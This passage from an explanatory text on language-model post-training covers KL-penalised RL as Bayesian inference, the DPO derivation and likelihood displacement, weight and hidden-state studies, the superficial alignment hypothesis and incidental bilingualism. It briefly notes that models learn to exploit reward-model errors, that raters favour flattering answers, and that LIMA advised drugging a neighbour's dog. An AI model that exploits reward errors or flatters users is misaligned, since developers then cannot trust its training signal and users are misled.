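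| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.9999 |

With $\beta = 1$, the best output, C, becomes the most common by a small margin, and the worst output still appears about a third of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model almost always writes C. The probability of B rises at $\beta = 1$ and falls slightly at $\beta = 0.5$, because an output becomes more likely only when its $e^{r/\beta}$ is larger than $Z$.

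Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. Training multiplies the odds of C over B by $e^{(2-1)/\beta}$, just as each translation example in a prompt multiplied the odds of "translations follow" by ten. At $\beta = 1$, a reward difference of 2.3 changes the odds about as much as one of those examples.

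"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that the method works because of the penalty for diverging from the original model, rather than because of reward maximisation. Reinforcement learning without the penalty makes the text degenerate, while methods that move a model towards a chosen target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results. The Bayesian reading also connects training with filtering, because a program that samples from the unchanged model and discards unacceptable outputs also samples from an updated distribution, although it needs extra sampling for every request.

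### Consequences for control

The reward applies to the whole output. At each position, the optimum multiplies a token's old probability by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over continuations sampled from the starting model after that token, then rescales. An opening word such as "Sorry" becomes more likely if the answers that begin with it tend to score well. A whole-output reward therefore suits qualities of an entire answer, such as its length or whether it is a refusal, while the next-token loss of SFT addresses these only through imitation. But one judgement covers hundreds of tokens without indicating which ones made the answer better.

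Preference training also lowers the probability of bad outputs. In the example, A's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.35 or lower because its reward is low. SFT on copies of C would also lower A's probability, but only because probabilities add up to 1. The SFT data would contain no information that A is worse than B.

However, the formula never reduces a positive probability to zero, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive. Suppose a model abuses the user once in 100 answers and the developer wants this to happen once in a million. The odds must fall by a factor of about 10,000, which requires a reward gap of 9.2 times $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, Bradley–Terry gives a gap that large only when raters prefer the polite answer 9,999 times in 10,000. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 72% preference is enough, but the low penalty also magnifies every other preference in the data, including mistaken ones. For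 strict prohibitions, Korbak and colleagues describe a different target, which gives each forbidden output a probability of zero and rescales the rest without changing their relative probabilities.

The opposite limit is that a reward cannot create outputs the starting model never produces, because the formula multiplies their starting probability, which is zero. Language models give almost every text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the obstacle is sampling. For example, if an output has a starting probability of one in a billion and a reward 2 points above all others, the formula at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise its probability to about a third. But a developer who sampled a million outputs would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and reinforcement learning cannot reward an output that the model hasn't written. Running SFT first helps because it makes good answers common enough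 to sample.

### Deriving DPO

DPO uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the trained model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible output, which is impractical. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Let $s^*(y)$ stand for the logarithm of new over old probability, the first logarithm in the formula above. Then

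$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s^*(y_w) - s^*(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues then replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose its weights $\theta$ to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. With $s_\theta(y)$ for the same logarithm computed from $\pi_\theta$, this gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

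The average is over the collected comparisons. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is $\beta$ times how much more the trained model favours the winner over the loser than the starting model did.

For the three outputs at $\beta = 1$, the log of the new probability divided by the old is −0.68 for A, 0.32 for B and 1.32 for C. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each minus $\log Z$, which is 0.68. The new and old probabilities therefore determine the rewards up to a constant, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

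Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less effect. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

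### Where practice departs from the formula

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways preference training can fail. The target distribution can be wrong because the rewards don't capture what people want, or training can fail to reach that distribution.

Disagreement between annotators affects the reward used in training. Korbak and colleagues collect agreement rates from three RLHF projects. Annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time in two of them, and with researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish careless mistakes from real differences of opinion, since both shrink the estimated reward gap. Training can then turn a divided opinion into nearly fixed behaviour. If 70% of annotators prefer one of two outputs that were equally likely before training, the reward gap is 0.85. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes the preferred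 output 70% of the time, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it does so 99.98% of the time.

Some patterns of judgement don't fit the model. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. Raters also have consistent biases, which collecting more data won't remove. Lambert lists preferences for answers that are longer, flatter the user, share the user's opinions or open well. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that tolerates reversed labels, but a bias that most raters share doesn't look like an error in the data. The reward model adds further errors, which a language model can learn to exploit.

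The target is also difficult to reach. Developers train on a limited number of samples and stop before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance but not the true reward. The exact Bayesian result probably doesn't hold under early stopping, although it may still be a fair guide. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in Anthropic's experiments.

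DPO has further problems that come from its data. If a dataset recorded C beating B 73% of the time, the loss would be lowest at a margin of exactly 1, as the derivation requires. But preference datasets often contain only one judgement of each pair. In that case, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, and how far the model moves depends partly on when the developer stops training. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that, starting from the RLHF optimum, widening the gap between winner and loser lowers the DPO loss further, so the two methods have different optima.

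*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that DPO's set of solutions includes all of RLHF's, plus others. DPO constrains only the outputs in its preference pairs, whereas RLHF scores whatever the model writes during training. The survey reports that DPO can perform worse when the model's outputs differ from those in the dataset, and can have a lower win rate than RLHF.

DPO can make the preferred output less likely. Suppose the only judgement about the three outputs is that C beats B. With $\beta = 1$, DPO could lower C from 0.10 to 0.05 and B from 0.20 to 0.02. The margin would rise from 0 to 1.6 and the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.18, so training would appear to succeed. But A, the worst output, would rise from 0.70 to 0.93, and the average reward would fall from 0.40 to 0.12.

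*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this fall in the preferred output's probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the outputs that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing. It can also be catastrophic, even when the training data is a single prompt with one-token answers. The effect is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log probability of both preferred and rejected replies fell on test data after DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the preferred replies that became less likely in the first pass through the data became even less likely in each of the next three. A modified loss reduced that share to 4.21%.

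Displacement is more likely when the preferred and rejected replies are similar. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), lowering the probability of a rejected reply can also lower that of a preferred reply that resembles it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) identifies the logarithm in the loss as another cause. Halving a small probability changes the margin as much as doubling a large one, so the loss favours suppressing the rejected reply. When both replies lose probability, it shifts to outputs that no judge has seen. A falling DPO loss is therefore not enough to show that the model writes better answers, and developers have to sample its outputs and check them.

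### What changes in the weights

Many different changes to a network could produce the same probabilities that the formulas describe. Several studies from 2026 compared the internals of models before and after training, but coarse comparisons reveal little. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that SFT barely changed the direction of a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a text. The cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after SFT stayed above 0.96 on every task and in every layer, where 1 means an identical direction.

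Earlier researchers had found that preference training changes only a small part of a model's weights. To explain this, Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, examined gradients, which show how strongly each weight affects the quantity that training optimizes. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the gradient is the gradient for the preferred reply minus the gradient for the rejected one, and the two largely cancel where the replies share words. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, 91% to 95% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

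A few difficult pairs also had much of the influence on training, as expected from the weighting in the loss. After three passes through 1,000 pairs, the top tenth accounted for 52% of the total weight in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, up from 11–12% after the first pass.

Sasaki and Sato also report that, in GPT-2 models, DPO for helpfulness interfered 11 to 35 times less with a second set of preferences than SFT did. Part of this difference may come from scale, since they multiply the DPO gradients by $\beta$ but not the SFT gradients. However, they also found less interference under DPO with a measure that doesn't depend on scale. The 1% of weights with the largest gradients for each of the two goals overlapped by 11% to 25% under DPO and 49% to 68% under SFT. The cancellation depends on shared wording, so it may weaken or disappear when the two replies have little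 in common. The theory also assumes that the network responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights, which may not hold throughout training.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, studied how preference training changes a model's weights. They trained Qwen and Llama models with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small update to add to each one. They split each update into a head, its 16 strongest directions, and a tail containing the rest. Across 12 combinations of model, training data and algorithm (including DPO and reinforcement learning), a few directions grew much stronger than the others, but the tail remained.

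To find out what each part of a DPO update did, researchers trained two updates on synthetic tasks with checkable answers. One run favoured short, direct tasks and the other tasks with several steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with each part loaded into the original model.

| Part loaded | Direct run: familiar tasks | Direct run: unfamiliar tasks | Multi-step run: familiar tasks | Multi-step run: unfamiliar tasks |
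|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 8.6 | 16.1 | 8.6 |
| Whole update | 22.6 | 6.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 |
| Head only | 0.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 17.5 |
| Tail only | 15.7 | 8.9 | 15.9 | 8.3 |

The tail (the weaker directions) had almost no effect alone. The head (the strongest directions) alone changed the model's behaviour greatly, but made it worse on familiar tasks than no preference training. The model improved on those tasks only with both parts. When the researchers combined the head from one run with the tail from another, the model behaved much like it did with the head alone, with an average difference of about 3 percentage points across six scores. A tail therefore seems to be useful only with the head that developed alongside it, and it would be a mistake to discard the tail and keep only the head.

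The same study tested whether the pairs have to match their prompts. When each prompt was given a pair of replies from a different prompt, the multi-step run's accuracy on familiar tasks was 3.1%, compared with 32.5% after normal training and 13.9% before training. In these runs, the model evidently learned more from DPO than a general style of answer. The tasks were artificial and the updates used LoRA, so the results may not carry over to full training of a large assistant.

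### What changes in the hidden states

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured which parts of a network favour the preferred answer. It used ConFiQA, a set of questions that each come with a passage contradicting what the model learned in pretraining. The preferred answer is the one in the passage. The researchers set the output of each of the 32 attention layers in Llama-3-8B to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's score for the preferred answer relative to the alternative.

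The starting model had already had SFT. On 283 of 300 questions, at least one of its layers raised the preferred answer's relative score by more than 0.5 and at least one other lowered it by more than 0.5. DPO changed the layers' effects by 1.00 on average, and the average effect changed sign in 8 of the 32 layers. After training, 11 layers still lowered the preferred answer's relative score on average. This fits the formula, in which training makes some outputs the model could already produce more likely and leaves the alternatives possible.

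The researchers then kept the model's weights fixed and trained small controllers, with 256 to 16,384 parameters in total, to adjust its hidden states at a few places. The controllers learned from preference pairs, using a loss of the same form as DPO's.

| Llama-3-8B on ConFiQA | Output contains the passage's answer (%) | Output is exactly that answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4 | 3.7 |
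| DPO | 88.9 | 44.0 |
| Controller, active on the prompt only | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Controller, active throughout | 81.9 | 0.0 |

A very small change produced most of DPO's gain in choosing the right answer, which is further evidence that the starting model could already do the task and that training mainly made it more reliable. The last column shows that choosing the answer and controlling its format are separate, since the two controllers differed by less than a point on the first measure and by 65 points on the second. Training data and computing power were not equal across methods, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them.

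Adding a fixed direction to a model's hidden states can sometimes approximate the effect of preference training. *MetaSteer* (2026) writes this as $h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha d$, where $h_0$ is the original hidden state, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. The approximation is reasonable for small changes to a choice between the same two tokens. However, different pairs of tokens can require different directions, and one fixed direction cannot represent behaviour that should depend on the context, such as refusing a dangerous request and answering a harmless one.

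*The Value Axis* (2026) examined a direction in models' hidden states that it interprets as encoding whether the model is on the right track. It used DPO to train 50 models, each to prefer one word. In 44 of them, the preferred word scored highest on this axis more often than before training, and the average rise across all 50 was 15.2 percentage points. But pushing the hidden states for the preferred option along the axis did not make the model select it more often. The axis seems to reflect what the model learned to prefer, but this test provides no evidence that it controls the choice.

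Preference methods can also differ in how they change a model's internal representations. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. They then trained a simple classifier to tell preferred replies from rejected ones using only the hidden states. DPO made this harder in Llama and Qwen, while KTO and GRPO made it easier. Answer quality hardly reflected these changes. On MT-Bench, DPO raised Llama's average from 6.33 to 6.45 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 7.39. ORPO, by contrast, cut Llama's score to 2.12 but left SmolLM's almost unchanged, at 4.70 compared with 4.84. The researchers did not alter the internal features to test their effects, so the measurements show where the models differ but not which differences cause the behaviour.

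## How much post-training adds to what pretraining learned

Many of the results so far suggest that post-training mainly makes a base model more likely to do things it could already do. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalized this idea as the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text as a helpful expert, a troll or a quiz page would, and post-training makes it respond as the expert would. If this is right, a small number of examples should be enough for post-training.

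### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta. They trained it with SFT on 1,000 requests with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, and used no preference training. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

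Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models available in April 2023 on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. The DaVinci003 result attracted attention because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. But the two models had different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. A fairer comparison was with the same LLaMA base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Workers tended to prefer LIMA, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

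Tests on a 7-billion-parameter model supported this. Training on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers, while filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. A few examples of the right kind could also fix a specific weakness. In 10 test conversations, 15 of LIMA's 42 answers failed. A new version, trained with 30 added example dialogues, failed on 1 of 46.

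LIMA was less reliable at refusing. Only 13 of its training examples contained a full or partial refusal. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without leaving signs, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. Their evidence therefore supports the hypothesis much better for the style of typical answers than for preventing unwanted ones.

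### Measuring adaptation in bits

The hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge", "abilities" or "format", and its supporters have measured different things: the number of training examples, the number of weights changed, or the length of a prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put all three on one scale by asking for the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the model. In symbols,

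$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to those weights. This length is called the *task complexity*. A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems without a model would have to contain everything needed to read English and plan a calculation. With a model, a few lines of text might be enough. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model.

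In the experiments, each program is a Python script plus the data it needs, and standard software libraries don't count toward its size. If the program includes a prompt, it stores the text compressed using the model's own predictions. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so text that the model predicts with high probability adds little to the program's size. In the earlier example of a text beginning "The study found that", "participants", at 8%, would take 3.6 bits and "students", at 3%, would take 5.1.

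A program based on a small dataset stores the examples in the same way and fine-tunes the model on them before the model answers test questions. A program based on an adapter, such as a LoRA update, stores the trained numbers directly, usually at 16 bits each. The smallest LoRA update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 8,192 numbers and takes about 131,000 bits.

The measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the computing power needed to run it. A prompt adds the same length whether a researcher wrote it at the first attempt or picked it from thousands of candidates.

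The results are upper bounds on task complexity. A 4,000-bit program that reaches the target proves that the complexity is at most 4,000 bits, but a shorter program may exist, and no general procedure can find the shortest one. The method can therefore show only that adapting a model takes little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also had no good way to estimate the length of the shortest program that works without a model. They assumed, plausibly but without measuring it, that these tasks are complex to begin with.

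### What short programs can do

One study used SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, which have public training data, and took each model from the end of its first pretraining stage. This avoids much of the confusion that midtraining causes in other studies of base models.

With a minimal prompt and no adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. On English–French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43.

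Most of those bits may not describe the task. The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts, and the Python script for a few-shot prompt takes 3,704 bits before it includes any examples. If the two programs above were few-shot prompts, their examples took about 650 bits for mathematics and 290 for translation, or 82 and 36 bytes. This fits the Bayesian account of prompting, in which the examples select a behaviour that the model has already learned.

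Following detailed instructions took longer programs. IFEval tests this with requests that include rules a program can check, such as writing only in lower case or using no commas. Reaching the models' best scores on it took programs slightly longer than $10^7$ bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. The short mathematics and translation programs did not have to reach the models' best scores, so the comparison with them isn't quite fair. For Olmo3 7B, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that reaching the best score took about 25 million bits on IFEval and about 5 million on GSM8K. Prompts did best among the shortest programs, small datasets among those of medium length and adapters among the longest, so each of the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis applies to a different part of the range of program lengths.

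### The same tasks after post-training

Pretraining was essential for high scores. Starting from random weights, no program got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K or 26.6% on IFEval. After the first stage of pretraining, the best programs reached 67.6% and 68.5%. For SmolLM3, the best GSM8K score required about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits (6.2 gigabytes), roughly the size of a full set of new weights for the model.

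After post-training, program length hardly mattered beyond $10^4$ bits, or about 1.25 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the strong performance that pretraining makes possible. For control, this would mean that the developer supplies the missing information once, in the weights, so users no longer have to supply it in every prompt.

However, as the researchers point out, the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, so the models had practised the tasks they were tested on. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers repeated the comparison on English–French translation and on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They published those results only as curves in an appendix, and their text doesn't discuss whether post-training shortened the programs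 as much on these tasks. The evidence that post-training shortened the programs is therefore clearest for the two tasks the models had practised.

The comparison also includes midtraining, because the "pretrained" models were taken before that stage. SmolLM3 went through 3.2 trillion tokens of midtraining and long-context training, compared with 37.5 billion in post-training. For Olmo3 7B, the amounts were 150 billion and 45 billion. Post-training included SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the study did not test any stage separately, so it gives no estimate of what preference training contributed.

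One result doesn't fit the idea that later training only improves access to what pretraining learned. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% before midtraining to 82.8% after post-training. The lower figure is the best that any of the programs achieved, including ones that retrained every weight on up to 395,000 mathematics examples. Midtraining and post-training together evidently added something to the model that training on those examples did not.

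### Tasks that keep improving with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested LIMA's prediction that a few examples are enough. They trained Llama and Mistral base models with SFT on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores rose roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is the score and $D$ is the number of examples. If $b$ were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply the score by about 1.15. On GSM8K, the trend continued through the full training set of 7,500 examples.

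The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as LIMA would predict, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The researchers also trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of each task. GPT-4o then judged which model's answers were better.

| Task | LIMA examples: accuracy | Task examples: accuracy | LIMA examples: win rate | Task examples: win rate |
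|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions with several steps | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong more often, apparently because its answers read like a chatbot's. This weakens LIMA's evidence, which consisted mostly of such judgements. A study that scores only how good answers look will tend to miss changes in their accuracy and find that post-training affects only style.

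Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether training helps a model use new information. They collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ended and wrote questions that took an extra step to answer, such as who is the father of the artist who had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% correctly. A version trained on LIMA's examples answered 48%, and a version trained on multi-step questions answered 71%. General practice in answering therefore explains some of the gain, but practice in multi-step reasoning added more. All of this training was SFT, so the results don't show how preference training would compare.

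Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a second critic. Vergara-Browne and colleagues summarise Lambert's objection as saying that a model that already had the ability should reach its best score after very little training, but on many tasks it doesn't. They reply that the definition should include the target score, because reaching 72% can take very little information even if reaching 95% takes a great deal.

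The two sides also use different standards to judge how much post-training adds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their largest training dataset, the one for GSM8K, at about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, or under 4 megabytes. SmolLM3's pretraining used about 32 terabytes. A model can therefore keep improving through thousands of examples, as the critics found, and still receive a tiny amount of information compared with pretraining. But the reply's new definition makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because it calls for a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score, and the researchers decline to set a threshold for either. For a developer, the critics' version is often more useful, because the last 20 points of accuracy may determine whether a system is usable.

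### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of the effect of post-training can be reproduced in a model's last layer alone. That layer turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token, while the layers before it relate the words of the text to one another. The researchers trained only the last layer of base Llama-2 models to match the token probabilities of the official chat versions as closely as possible. They call whatever this transfers "superficial" because it can change which words the model picks but not how it processes the text.

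| Llama-2 13B | GSM8K: correct | AdvBench (harmful requests): unsafe answers | TruthfulQA: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7% | 80% | 23% |
| Base model trained on LIMA's examples | 11% | 82% | 51% |
| Base model with URIAL | 18% | 5% | 50% |
| Base model with a new last layer | 23% | 0% | 55% |
| Chat version | 32% | 0% | 71% |

Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, the new last layer provided all of the chat version's gain in safety, 58% of its gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The altered model's probabilities almost matched the chat version's for about the first ten tokens of an answer, and after that the gap widened.

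One GSM8K problem is to find the total cost of several orders from a bakery. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new last layer, it began "To find the total cost", worked out the three subtotals correctly, and then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat version wrote the same subtotals and got the correct answer, 694. The new layer made the model work in steps, but its addition was still unreliable.

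Vergara-Browne and colleagues dispute this definition of "superficial". They see no reason to restrict the term to changes in one layer, and when they trained only the last layer of Olmo3 7B on GSM8K, the program was long and its accuracy was low compared with other methods. The last layer of Llama-2 7B has about 131 million weights, which would take about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Their experiment does not exactly repeat the original, because they trained the layer on examples of the task, whereas Chen and colleagues copied the chat model's probabilities to avoid bringing in knowledge from other data.

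If a new last layer is enough to make the base model refuse AdvBench's harmful requests, the model's hidden states must already distinguish them from ordinary ones. AdvBench's requests are openly harmful, however, so this may not hold for disguised ones. The chat versions had gone through SFT and preference training, and the experiment does not show which of them led the model to refuse.

### Reinforcement learning and new abilities

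A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones easier to sample. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A problem that it solves once in 100 attempts therefore counts as solved 92% of the time when $k$ is 256.

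The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on test problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was much better with one attempt and slightly worse with 256. This can happen if training raises the success rate on problems the model already solves fairly often and lowers it on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose one problem's success rate rises from 10% to 60% while another's falls from 1% to 0.01%. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5.5% to about 30%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 51%.

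Given repeated attempts at the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23. Training a model on worked solutions from a stronger one raised its scores however many attempts it was allowed per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods they tested stay within the base model's abilities, but that learning from a stronger model can extend them.

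Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model given 1,024 attempts can reach the right one through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues counted a correct answer only if another language model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning beat its base version at every $k$ up to 1,024 on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

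Yue and colleagues checked some reasoning by hand. Among the hardest AIME problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one sound solution to 5 of 6 and the trained model to 4 of 6. These samples are too small to settle the matter, and the automated judge can make mistakes. Even a clear win for the trained model at 1,024 attempts would not prove that an ability is new, because the base model could produce sound solutions too rarely for any to appear in that many samples.

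The limit also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure that finds problems the base model can barely solve or cannot solve, adds teacher guidance on them, then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This agrees with the earlier finding about stronger models, since the new solutions came partly from the teacher.

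These experiments apply to preference training only by analogy. The reweighting formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty holds for any reward, whether it comes from a program or from people's judgements. But Yue and colleagues ran their main comparison of algorithms without the penalty. When they added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply, although the formula suggests that staying closer to the base model preserves its variety. Preference data can also contain answers written by people or by stronger models, which may teach a model things it would not have produced itself.

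The measure also doesn't transfer well to tasks such as summarization, because a program can't mark a summary right or wrong as it can a mathematics answer. For control, the first attempt matters more than the best of 256, because a user normally sees only one answer. A base model that gives a good answer once in 100 attempts has the ability, but its developer doesn't yet control the model.

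## Translation

A base model can learn to translate without anyone deliberately teaching it. A program of only 3,992 bits greatly improved Olmo3 7B's English–French translation, so the model must already have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. Translation is easier to score than open-ended conversation because reference translations exist and professional translators can mark errors. Several projects have published scores before and after particular training stages.

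### Accidental translations in web text

One page in a web crawl advertises a loft in Toronto, first in French and then in English. A model that can use the French half predicts the English half much better, so learning to translate lowers its next-token loss on that page. The same is true of bilingual dictionaries, thesis abstracts and software manuals.

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, measured how much bilingual text was in the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. They call the presence of this text *incidental bilingualism*. One program tagged the language of each token, and another looked for sentences with matching meanings inside each bilingual passage. Across 44 languages paired with English, 1.4% of passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. They found more than 30 million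 translated pairs in total, including over a million for the best-represented languages and at least thousands for every language in the study.

Only 20 of the 100 bilingual English–French passages that the researchers checked by hand contained translations. Others quoted foreign titles, switched languages mid-conversation, or combined unrelated content on one web page. But the translated pairs were good. A translation system trained from scratch on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

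Briakou and colleagues tested whether the translation pairs mattered by training smaller models on a sample of PaLM's data. They then trained the same models again after replacing the passages that contained translations, about 0.5% of the sample, with other bilingual text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

| Model size | No examples: all data | No examples: translations removed | Five examples: all data | Five examples: translations removed |
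|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.5 | 5.1 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 22.2 | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The smaller model lost more than half of its score without examples, while the larger one lost less than a tenth. An 8-billion-parameter model trained almost entirely on English still scored 17.3, although it could translate only from languages in the Latin script. The filters had probably let some foreign text through. The researchers did not retrain the full-size PaLM, so it is unknown how much that model depends on the pairs.

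Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) filtered the data more thoroughly and found a larger effect in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. Removing every bilingual document, about 2% of the text, cut the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with translations, roughly 0.3% of the text, raised it to 20.2, while restoring only the much more common documents that mix languages without translating raised it to just 12.4.

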